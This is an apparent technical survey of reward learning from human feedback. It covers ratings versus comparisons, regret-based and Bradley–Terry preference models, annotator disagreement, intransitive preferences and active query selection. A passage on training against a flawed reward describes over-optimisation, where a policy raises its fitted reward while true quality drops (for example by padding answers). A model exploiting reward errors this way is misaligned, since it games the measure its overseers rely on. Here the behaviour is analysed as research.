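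When they used the final reward model to train a chatbot, the chatbot's score on the Arena Hard benchmark rose from 55.7 to 58.6 with PPO and to 85.0 with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't need a second network to estimate future reward.

### Collecting both

Training in two stages is one way to combine the forms. SCoRa, the model in which Fageot and colleagues treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary reference option, instead fits both at once. If people can give only two answers to each question, the model's probabilities are

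P(B over A) = σ(2(b − a)) and P(thumbs up for A) = σ(2(a − r)),

where a and b are the scores of the two options and r is the score of the reference. Training adjusts all the scores, including r, to fit both kinds of data, with a penalty that keeps them moderate. The factor of 2 only changes the unit.

Under these formulas, ratings work well for telling a poor run from an excellent one, and comparisons work better for telling two excellent runs apart. Suppose the reference has a score of 0. A run with a score of −1 gets a thumbs up 12% of the time, and a run with a score of 4 almost always gets one, so a few ratings are enough to tell them apart. A run with a score of 5 also gets a thumbs up almost always, so ratings can barely distinguish it from the run with a score of 4. In a direct comparison between those two, the run with a score of 5 wins 88% of the time.

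Fageot and colleagues tested the model on simulated judgments of 100 options, with a fixed budget to spend on ratings, comparisons or both. When the two cost the same and the learner chose pairs at random, mixing them brought no benefit, and comparisons alone had a slight edge. Mixing did better than either form alone when several conditions held together:

- A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating.
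- A few options were far better than the rest, and errors about the best options counted most.
- The learner collected ratings first and used them to steer the comparisons towards options that looked good.

The gain was largest when the learner also knew which of five groups each option belonged to. With the largest budget, accuracy at the top of the ranking, measured as a weighted correlation with the true scores, rose from about 0.6 with comparisons or ratings alone to over 0.9 with both. The split between them made little difference as long as each got at least 10% of the budget.

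These tests used only simulated judgments, which followed the same kind of model that the learner assumed and had none of the drift or context effects that make human ratings unreliable. The budget was also very large. Half of it would provide 500 ratings of each option, and Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that one user is unlikely to give several independent ratings of the same thing. Part of the benefit may come from choosing pairs well and not from the ratings themselves, since the comparison-only learner in the main tests had no ratings to guide it and picked pairs at random.

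The assumption about effort won't hold everywhere either. Shah and colleagues' participants took about as long to compare two photographs as to estimate one person's age. With long texts or videos, most of the time goes into reading or watching, so someone who has read or watched two of them can rate and compare them with little extra effort. Fageot and colleagues expect a mixture of ratings and comparisons to be more useful in such cases, although their simulations counted the effort of each judgment separately.

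## Where human judgments depart from the models

Simulated annotators follow whatever formula a researcher gives them, but people may not. When a learner fits a reward to human comparisons in the usual way, it relies on four assumptions:

- People judge a segment by the sum of its rewards.
- One set of scores describes every annotator.
- Preferences never run in a circle, and the chance of an upset depends only on the gap between two scores.
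- Annotators see what matters and ignore what doesn't.

### Outcomes and decisions

Suppose a delivery van loses one point for every step it takes before reaching its destination. Two clips start from the same spot, five steps from the destination. The van drives two steps towards the destination in one clip and two steps away from it in the other. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, although most people would surely prefer the clip in which the van drives towards the destination.

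Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar example to argue that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

Here V*(s) is the expected return from state s under the best policy, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then following the best policy. A perfect step adds nothing to the regret, and a mistake adds whatever it costs. The probability of preferring clip 1 is σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1). If every action has a certain result, the sum simplifies to

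regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)).

The van's best possible return from the start is −5. The clip in which it drives towards the destination has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other clip ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people who had learned to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out preferences, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the recorded choice.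 The regret model fit the preferences better, but neither model predicted single choices well, partly because the data included answers of "same".

With fewer than about 100 preferences, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the summed-reward model did, but with about 180 or more, both always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the summed-reward model, and without those pairs it did worse than a policy that moved at random.

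Regret measures the quality of decisions, which can differ from the quality of outcomes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) separates regret from the change in expected return, calculated as the sum of rewards plus V*(end) minus V*(start). If a robot runs across a wet floor with a full cup and happens not to slip, the run scores well on the change in expected return but badly on regret. The two measures agree when each action has only one possible result, as in the delivery game, so the data from that game can't show which one people use.

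When people judge decisions rather than outcomes, their comparisons can reveal more about how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a gamble is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. Someone who judges outcomes will prefer winning to the safe action, and the safe action to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. However the gamble turns out, someone who judges decisions will prefer the safe action if the prize is 9 and the gamble if it is 11. Their comparisons therefore show whether the gamble is worth taking, even if they never make a mistake.

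The regret model works only if annotators can recognise the best decision, which is hard in an unfamiliar task. It is also harder to fit, because the best policy changes whenever the learner revises its estimate of the reward. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between summed reward and regret that assumes only that the annotator understands what tends to happen under the policy being judged.

Instructions can change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried showing participants the regret or summed reward of each clip, training them to judge by one of these measures, and rewording the question. The first two brought people close to the intended model, but showing the numbers isn't practical because it requires already knowing the reward. In a follow-up, participants trained on one task didn't apply one of the models to a new task, perhaps because they were tired. Rewording the question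 had a significant effect only for some models in some settings. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to pick the clip in which better things happen, which directs attention to outcomes.

The distinction between regret and summed reward matters less for chatbots. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the two predict the same preferences when both segments start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. A single response to a prompt is usually treated as one step, so most of the difference disappears. The difference could matter again when annotators judge parts of long conversations or of an agent's work.

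### One set of scores for people who disagree

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. In pairwise votes, A beats B by 55 to 45 and beats C by the same margin. But if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks B first.

This follows from how training works. Each comparison pushes the scores, and the pushes cancel when every option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Against the other two options, B averages 0.45 + 1 = 1.45 wins, A averages 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, and C averages 0.45 + 0 = 0.45. The fitted scores must follow the same order. If we set A's score to 0, B gets 0.53 and C gets −0.99.

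| Pair | Actual votes | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B leads because it always beats C, so the fit scores it above A. Ranking options by their average wins is the same as using the Borda count, the voting rule that picked the worse strategy in Zhao and colleagues' argument about strength of preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the fit follows this rule whenever the judgments depend on hidden context, their term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the learner's data, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they received.

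B may be a reasonable winner, since nobody ranks it last, while 45% of people rank A last. But a developer who fits Bradley–Terry scores has adopted this voting rule, perhaps without knowing it. Like other voting rules, it can reward lying. If A's supporters reported the ranking A, C, B instead, B's average would fall to 0.90 and A would win with 1.10. The winner also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. A comes first if they compare it with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

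Counting wins can also hide a large benefit to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 20% of users have low incomes and each gains 10 from the information, while everyone else loses 0.1 in wasted time, the average benefit of mentioning the grant is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.92. But 80% of comparisons would favour leaving it out.

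There is a proof that no algorithm can always recover the order of the options' average values from comparisons alone. The usual fit gets this order right when hidden context adds independent variation of the same kind to every option. The grant doesn't meet this condition, because it matters enormously to some people and hardly at all to others.

Pairwise comparisons may not show what kind of disagreement exists. If half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone answered at random. Full rankings would show that B is always in the middle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general result that when annotators differ, pairwise choices can't identify the mix of preferences, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

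To make disagreement visible, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each option. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, with

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(sA² + sB²)).

One version of Thurstone's model has a separate amount of noise for each option, learned from the data. Another version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution suggests that people judge the option by different standards.

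The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The combined data used to train the reward model didn't indicate which standard applied to each pair. Using prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, they measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one. The "cautious" models score each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution.

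| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from caution. When the same two models scored answers by their average, they rated the harmful answer higher 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, more often than the single-score model did. The test covered only the reward models' choices, and no chatbot was trained on them. Caution makes sense here because one side of the disagreement concerns harm. In other cases, it could penalise a useful answer merely because people disagree about it.

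### Circles

A model that gives each option a single score rules out circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) sets out the weakest common version of this requirement. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least half the time.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether individuals break this rule. Amos Tversky reported circular choices in 1969, but *Risky decision making* notes that later studies failed to reproduce his pattern. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsidered his data along with more than 20 other studies and found no unambiguous evidence that people break the rule. Occasional mistakes can produce circular choices even when the underlying preferences are not circular.

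Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate mistakes from real circles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. People make most of their mistakes when two options are nearly equal, and those choices tend to be slow. In two sets of repeated choices between lotteries, participants' choices were circular in 21% and 15% of the cases where a circle was possible. In 54% and 90% of those circles, respectively, every choice was fast, which suggests the circles were not mistakes. A stricter test that allowed for any kind of noise also found many real circles. Typically, people accepted a series of slightly smaller prizes in return for slightly better odds, then chose the original lottery over the last one because its prize was much larger, despite its much worse odds.

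A group's majority preferences can be circular even when every member's preferences are consistent. If three annotators rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when all rankings are equally likely, the chance of such a cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. Real annotators agree far more than this assumption implies, so the result shows that cycles are possible but not how common they are.

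Language models used as judges also produce circular preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 in judgments of long answers, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* reports 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model. A judge that chose at random would produce a circle in 25% of cases, so some of these circles may be noise from close calls. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) suggests that others arise because answers have different strengths, such as brevity or style.

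A developer can rarely check a training set for circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Toyoda points out that failing to find inconsistencies doesn't show that preferences are consistent, and proposes a test that can provide positive evidence of consistency. His simulations used between 100 and 900 comparisons of every pair, while reward-learning data often contain only one comparison per pair.

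### Noise that two options share

Circular preferences seem to matter little for ranking chatbots. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million votes on 129 chatbots from Chatbot Arena. Statistical models that allow circular preferences improved predictions of new votes by at most 0.02%. But the votes clearly violated the assumption that the odds depend only on the score gap, because people chose more decisively between related chatbots than their scores predict.

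Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct contests that didn't end in a tie, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. Bakshi and colleagues measured this effect by modelling the win probability as σ(k × gap), where gap is the difference between the two models' scores. Relative to unrelated models, k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%.

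Thurstone's general model offers an explanation. Two versions of a chatbot share many strengths and weaknesses, so a prompt that suits one tends to suit the other, and a voter who likes one tends to like the other. This shared variation cancels in a comparison, so less noise obscures the difference in quality. The same pattern would appear if voters differed in how much they liked features that related models share.

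Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes compared unrelated models. The consequences for reward models are less certain. An Arena score describes a chatbot across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Training often compares two answers from the same policy, which are likely to be closely related. In human judgments of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a k of 1.17 for such pairs, but they didn't find the effect in the training portion of the data alone.

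### What the fit means when the model is wrong

Training produces a set of scores even when no scores can match people's choices. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that, with enough data, the fit approaches the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the true choice probabilities. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over pairs with more weight on those that annotators compare more often. Extra comparisons of A and B could therefore change the winner in the 55–45 example.

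Even the best-fitting model can describe human judgments poorly. In the example where the majority preferences of three annotators form a circle, the fitted model gives every answer the same score. It therefore predicts an even split for each pair, although two-thirds of the annotators prefer one of the two answers.

More data doesn't correct a wrong model, and stable scores don't prove that a model is right. Pukdee and colleagues generated artificial preferences that no Bradley–Terry model could match and compared them with preferences that one could match exactly. The best possible scores were the same in both cases. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came about equally close to them, but the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 6.6 percentage points when the model was wrong and 2.8 when it was right.

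The researchers also note that Bradley–Terry is always suitable when the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt are drawn independently from two separate sources. A response's correct score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the first source and its probability under the second. The model can be unsuitable when someone creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two are no longer independent.

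### Length, style and agreement

All these models assume that an annotator's choice reflects what the developer wants to measure, but annotators can judge only what they notice. Someone watching through a single camera may not be able to tell whether a robot has gripped a cup or only moved its hand in front of it. If many annotators make the same mistake, adding more of them makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

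Length is one source of shared error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that longer responses get higher scores because they are more likely to contain something the annotator wanted. Some of that preference is reasonable, so a developer can't simply remove the effect of length. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, controlling for length reduced the policy's advantage over human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, but most of the advantage remained.

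Style can be easier to learn than substance, as it was for ordinary DPO in Whitfill and Slocum's experiment. The result shows that training on annotators' choices can improve style without improving content, though it doesn't prove that the annotators cared too much about style. Arena addresses the problem by adjusting its rankings for length and formatting.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* separated tone from content by having a language model rewrite answers to be more polite while keeping every factual error. A judge who prefers the rewritten version must be responding to the tone. The judges in the study were language models, and people may be swayed by different things.

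Agreement is harder to detect because the annotator may share the user's mistake. If a user wrongly believes that two medicines are safe together, an annotator who believes the same will probably prefer the answer that confirms it. The HH-RLHF results show a related problem, a preference for compliance, which is not quite the same as flattery. The reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, since giving people what they ask for usually looks helpful.

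Annotators also sometimes give answers that differ from their own preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system changed their judgments to teach it the norms they thought it should follow.

### Training against a flawed reward

A small error in the fitted reward can have a large effect on the policy, because the best policy under the usual objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β). In the Pell Grant example, an 80–20 split gives a reward gap of log 4. If the penalty weight β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds against mentioning the grant by 4^10, or about a million, so the trained chatbot would almost never mention it even though one in five comparisons favoured doing so.

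Training also favors responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. If we pick the response with the highest fitted reward out of 10, its true quality is 1.1 above average and its reward overstates that quality by 1.1. With 1,000 responses, both figures rise to 2.3.

When a reward model's error is systematic, training a policy on it can raise the fitted reward while lowering true quality, which is called over-optimisation. Suppose each paragraph up to the fourth adds one point to an answer's true quality, and each later one subtracts a point. If annotators see only answers of one to four paragraphs, the reward model may learn that every paragraph adds a point. A policy trained on it could then produce eight-paragraph answers, with a fitted reward of 8 and a true quality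 of 0.

In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation experiments, people at first preferred the policy's summaries more often as the researchers let it move further from its starting point. Their preference then declined, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. With the strongest optimisation, the model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Recent evidence shows why the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, then tested them on prompts and responses from one of the four, UltraFeedback, using another reward model to supply the correct answers.

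| Training data | Average predicted reward gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 74.0% |

The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety, predicted larger gaps than the one trained on SHP but were less accurate. Large gaps therefore don't reliably show that a reward model is right about unfamiliar responses. A policy that moves away from the original data creates the same kind of mismatch, as it did in the failed Pong runs, though this experiment didn't train a policy.

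The penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits this drift, but it can't remove errors already present near the starting point, such as a preference for slightly longer answers. A stronger penalty also prevents useful changes. New comparisons of the policy's latest responses can correct errors that annotators recognise, but not those they share.

### Errors that ratings share

Ratings avoid some of these problems. One person's ratings can't form a circle, because any set of numbers has an order. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that least-squares regression on people's true values recovers each option's average value, so it would favour mentioning the Pell Grant. Regression on actual ratings does this only if everyone uses the same scale, and people often don't. Averaging also gives extra weight to people who use extreme numbers, which gives raters a reason to exaggerate.

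Related options cause correlated errors in ratings too. In PRISM, where people rated several chatbots' replies on one screen, Bakshi and colleagues found that ratings of replies from two versions of the same model tended to rise and fall together. After they removed other influences, the correlation was 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. Subtracting one rating from the other cancels some of this shared error, but only if the same person rated both replies.

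Ratings don't show whether people are judging outcomes or decisions. An annotator who gives a clip four stars may be rating the result, the robot's choices or, as the dog trainers' feedback suggested, the robot's improvement since its last attempt. Methods that fit a sum of step rewards to these ratings assume, as Christiano and colleagues' method does, that people judge a clip by the total reward of its steps.

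Length, style and agreement with the rater can also bias ratings. A confident but false answer can earn five stars just as it can win a comparison. Evidence from language-model judges suggests that small differences in tone have more influence when two answers are shown side by side, so ratings may reduce this error without removing it. A policy trained hard on a reward fitted to ratings will still learn to produce responses that raters overvalue.

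## How to choose the next question

Human comparisons are expensive, and each one carries at most one bit of information, with many carrying far less. If every reward function that fits the earlier answers ranks cup run B above run C, another question about B and C will teach the learner almost nothing. In active learning, the learner chooses its own questions to learn more from each answer. It scores every possible question with a formula called an acquisition function and asks the one with the highest score.

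Robotics researchers developed most of these methods for cases where one person teaches one robot and will answer only a few dozen questions.

### A belief about the weights

To score a question before asking it, the learner needs a record of which rewards are still plausible. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, keep this record as a probability distribution, called a belief. They assume that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of known features:

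R(trajectory) = w · Φ(trajectory) = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + …

The features Φ are measurements of the trajectory, and the weights w are what the learner has to find. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, uses five features for a driving task: distance from the edges of the road, position in the lane, speed, heading and distance from another car. At the start, all sets of weights up to a fixed overall size are equally likely. After each answer, the learner updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

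new p(w) ∝ p(w) × P(answer | w).

Here P(answer | w) is the probability that a person with weights w would give that answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B is σ(w · ψ), where ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B).

Suppose the cup runs have two features, speed and cleanliness. Run A scores 3 for speed and 1 for cleanliness, and run B scores 1 and 2, so ψ = (2, −1). If the annotator never makes mistakes, choosing B shows that 2w₁ − w₂ is negative, so the weight on cleanliness is more than twice the weight on speed. On a graph with the two weights as axes, the boundary 2w₁ − w₂ = 0 is a straight line through the origin at right angles to ψ, and the answer rules out all the weights on one side of it. With three features the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane. If the annotator sometimes makes mistakes, the answer makes the weights on the wrong side less likely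 instead of ruling them out.

Random questions become less useful as answers accumulate. Suppose earlier answers have narrowed the direction of w to a range of 5 degrees. A random question, represented by a line through the origin in a random direction, splits that range only once in 36 times on average. The rest of the time, the learner can already predict a consistent annotator's answer. A learner that always picks a question that cuts the range in half needs only four answers to narrow it from 90 degrees to below 6.

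With more features, nobody can write the belief down exactly, so the learner works with a random sample from it, for example 1,000 sets of weights. Finding the best sequence of questions is also computationally intractable. The learner therefore picks the best single question, updates the belief from the answer and picks again.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues choose the question whose answer should remove the most volume from the belief p(w), which starts with a total volume of 1. When an answer arrives, the learner multiplies p(w) by P(answer | w) for every w. Before rescaling, the remaining volume is the average of P(answer | w) over the belief, which is the probability P(answer) that the learner assigned to that answer beforehand. The answer therefore removes 1 − P(answer).

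The learner doesn't know which answer will come, so it picks the question for which even the less useful answer removes a lot:

score = min(1 − P(A), 1 − P(B)).

Because P(A) and P(B) sum to 1, the score can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 when the learner considers both answers equally likely. A later version averages over the two answers instead:

score = P(A)(1 − P(A)) + P(B)(1 − P(B)) = 1 − P(A)² − P(B)².

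This also peaks at 0.5 for an even split.

In simulated driving, volume removal found the reward faster than two alternatives. One drew two sets of weights at random from the belief and showed the best drive under each. The other searched a fixed sample of pairs instead of creating new ones. Sadigh also proved that choosing one question at a time removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy if the learner asks three times as many questions.

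However, a question can score well for removing volume without teaching anything about the person's weights. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that a pair of identical options gets the highest possible score. A person who sees the same run twice picks each copy half the time, whatever their weights, so P(A) and P(B) are both 0.5 and the score is 0.5. No other pair can score higher, because the squares of two probabilities that sum to 1 add up to at least 0.5.

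The answer to such a question multiplies the whole belief by 0.5. Ten such answers remove 99.9% of the volume, but once the learner rescales the belief to a total of 1, it is exactly what it was at the start. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that Sadigh's guarantee therefore implies little about learning.

The more practical danger is that volume removal can choose nearly identical options. Suppose a robot knows only that its user wants it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal would have it ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A perfect judge's answer would cut the range in half, but a real user can't see the difference and will guess.

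Volume removal still worked in earlier studies because, according to Bıyık and colleagues, the search for the highest-scoring pair usually gets stuck before it finds identical options, and the pairs where it gets stuck are often more informative.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question whose answer should most reduce the learner's uncertainty about the weights. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. The information gain of a question is

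gain = H(w) − average of H(w | answer),

where the average is over the answers the person might give. This quantity is the mutual information between the weights and the answer, and it is symmetric: the answer reveals as much about the weights as the weights would reveal about the answer. It can therefore also be written as

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w),

where the average is now over the belief. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would remain even if the learner knew the weights. The best question is one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

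Suppose there are only two hypotheses about the weights, and they are equally likely. The table compares three possible questions.

| Query | Chance of "A" under hypothesis 1 | Chance of "A" under hypothesis 2 | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 0.1 | 0 bits |

For query 1, the learner's uncertainty and the person's are both 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For query 2, the learner again expects an even split, so the first term is 1 bit. But under either hypothesis the person has a 95% chance of giving a particular answer, so the second term is only 0.29 bits and the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. The first formula gives the same result. The learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, and after either answer it is 95% sure of one of them, which leaves 0.29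 bits.

Volume removal can't distinguish query 1 from query 2, because it uses only the average probability of each answer, which is 50% for both. But it does reject query 3, which everyone answers the same way, such as whether the robot should drop the cup.

Allowing the answer "about equal" only partly fixes volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues model ties with a threshold, as in the Rao–Kupper model, and set it to 1 in their experiments. With three possible answers, the highest possible score is 0.67. An identical pair now scores slightly less, 0.64, but query 2, with the same gaps in reward as before, scores 0.59, so volume removal would still choose the identical pair, which is a useless question.

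Information gain takes about as much work to compute as volume removal, but it lacks a guarantee for a whole series of questions. The 2019 paper claimed a similar guarantee to Sadigh's, but the 2020 paper acknowledges that it doesn't hold.

### Simulations and user studies

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods on four simulated tasks, including driving a car, tossing an object into a basket and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. For each task they drew 100 random sets of true weights and simulated a person who answered according to the Bradley–Terry model. The learner chose each question from 500,000 random pairs. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in direction.

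Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks, with or without the "about equal" answer. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on, when a wrong answer can mislead the later choice of questions. They gave far fewer than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with random questions, since two random trajectories are often easy to tell apart.

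The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method produced each one. On all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions as easier (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, though this difference was significant only for driving and tossing. For those two tasks, participants then watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

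This is good evidence that information gain is better than volume removal. But the study had no group that answered random questions, so it can't show how much active selection helped. The participants also ranked the features by importance before they started, to encourage consistent answers, which probably made them behave more like the model than ordinary users would.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

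A neural network has far too many weights for an explicit probability distribution over them to be practical. Christiano and colleagues instead ask people to compare the pairs for which the predictions of their three reward models have the highest variance.

This rule avoids the flaw in volume removal. If one model gives A a 95% chance of winning and another gives it 5%, the variance of their predictions is 0.2. If the options are identical, every model predicts 50%, so the variance is zero and the learner skips the question.

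Variance is only a rough substitute for information gain. If two equally credible models give a 45% and a 55% chance that a person will prefer the first option, their predictions have the same variance as predictions of 1% and 11%. But the information gain is 0.007 bits in the first case and 0.037 bits in the second, because a person's answer is much less random when one option is clearly better.

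Three models are also a very small sample of the reward functions that could fit the data. Models trained on the same comparisons may all make the same mistake about a pair, and a learner that selects pairs by how much the models disagree won't select that one.

### Several questions at once

Choosing questions one by one can be slow. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), a learner that optimised each question separately took between 36 and 146 seconds per question, depending on the task. The user waits that long for a question that may take a few seconds to answer. Several people also can't answer questions at the same time, because each question depends on the previous answer.

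The alternative is to choose a batch of ten questions, for example, before seeing any of the answers. This reduced the time to about 3 seconds per question. The learner can't just take the ten highest-scoring questions, because they are often near-copies of one another, and once a person has answered one, the other nine add little. Checking every possible batch isn't feasible either, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 questions out of 200.

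Biyik and colleagues tested several shortcuts that all start from the 200 questions with the highest information gain. Successive elimination finds the two most similar questions, drops the less informative one and repeats until ten are left. Another method sorts the questions into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each.

Their best method uses a determinantal point process, a mathematical model that favours varied sets. In its simplest form, a set of two questions gets the score

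q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²),

where q₁ and q₂ are the information gains and s is the similarity of the questions, from 0 to 1. Two questions worth 0.7 bits each with a similarity of 0.95 score 0.02. Replacing one of them with a question worth only 0.5 bits, but with a similarity of 0.2, raises the score to 0.12. The learner builds the batch by repeatedly adding the question that raises the score most.

In simulations with 100 random sets of weights per task, this method learned fastest on every task except a lunar-landing game, where successive elimination was faster. Choosing the ten highest-scoring questions performed worst overall. The simulated people never made mistakes, which isolated the effect of the batch method but made the problem easier than it would be with real people.

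The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proved a version of the volume guarantee for batches, but with batches of ten it allows the learner ten times as many questions, because the proof assumes that nine of every ten provide no information. They suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, since the first few answers change the belief most.

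The researchers also asked ten people 150 questions each on driving and on tossing, using successive elimination. The learned driving looked sensible after about 70 questions, and the tossing after about 100. Two people had unusual views about collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other counted some collisions as near misses. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many answers the method saved.

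### New trajectories or a fixed pool

Sadigh and colleagues' learner creates its questions from scratch. It adjusts the starting situation and the actions in both trajectories until it finds the highest-scoring pair it can. The questions can therefore cover situations that rarely occur in recorded driving, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

The search gets harder as the robot gets more complicated. For the robot arm, Biyik and colleagues couldn't generate questions this way in a reasonable time, and on the lunar-landing and tossing tasks the search often produced poor questions. Picking from a pool of 500,000 pairs of random trajectories avoided both problems. The researchers acknowledge that batch learning was faster partly because it used this pool, while the one-by-one learner had to create new trajectories.

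The pool can be useful even if it contains no good behaviour. A person who compares two clumsy attempts still reveals how much speed matters to them relative to cleanliness, as long as the attempts differ in both. But their answers can't reveal the weight of a feature that never varies across the pool. For example, if no robot in the pool ever spills, the user's answers can't show how much they mind spills.

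### Demonstrations first

A single demonstration can narrow the belief more than a comparison, because the person chose it out of everything the robot could have done. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use demonstrations to find roughly the right weights and comparisons to refine them. They start the belief from

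p(w) ∝ exp(β w · Φ(demonstration)),

with the features summed over demonstrations if there are several. This makes weights more likely if they give the demonstration a high reward. The constant β sets how far the learner trusts the demonstrator.

In Bıyık and colleagues' tests with simulated users, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons matched the accuracy of 30 comparisons alone on driving, 35 on lunar landing and 20 on the robot arm. On the arm, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, three demonstrations gave worse results than one because they led the learner to assign more probability to the wrong weights.

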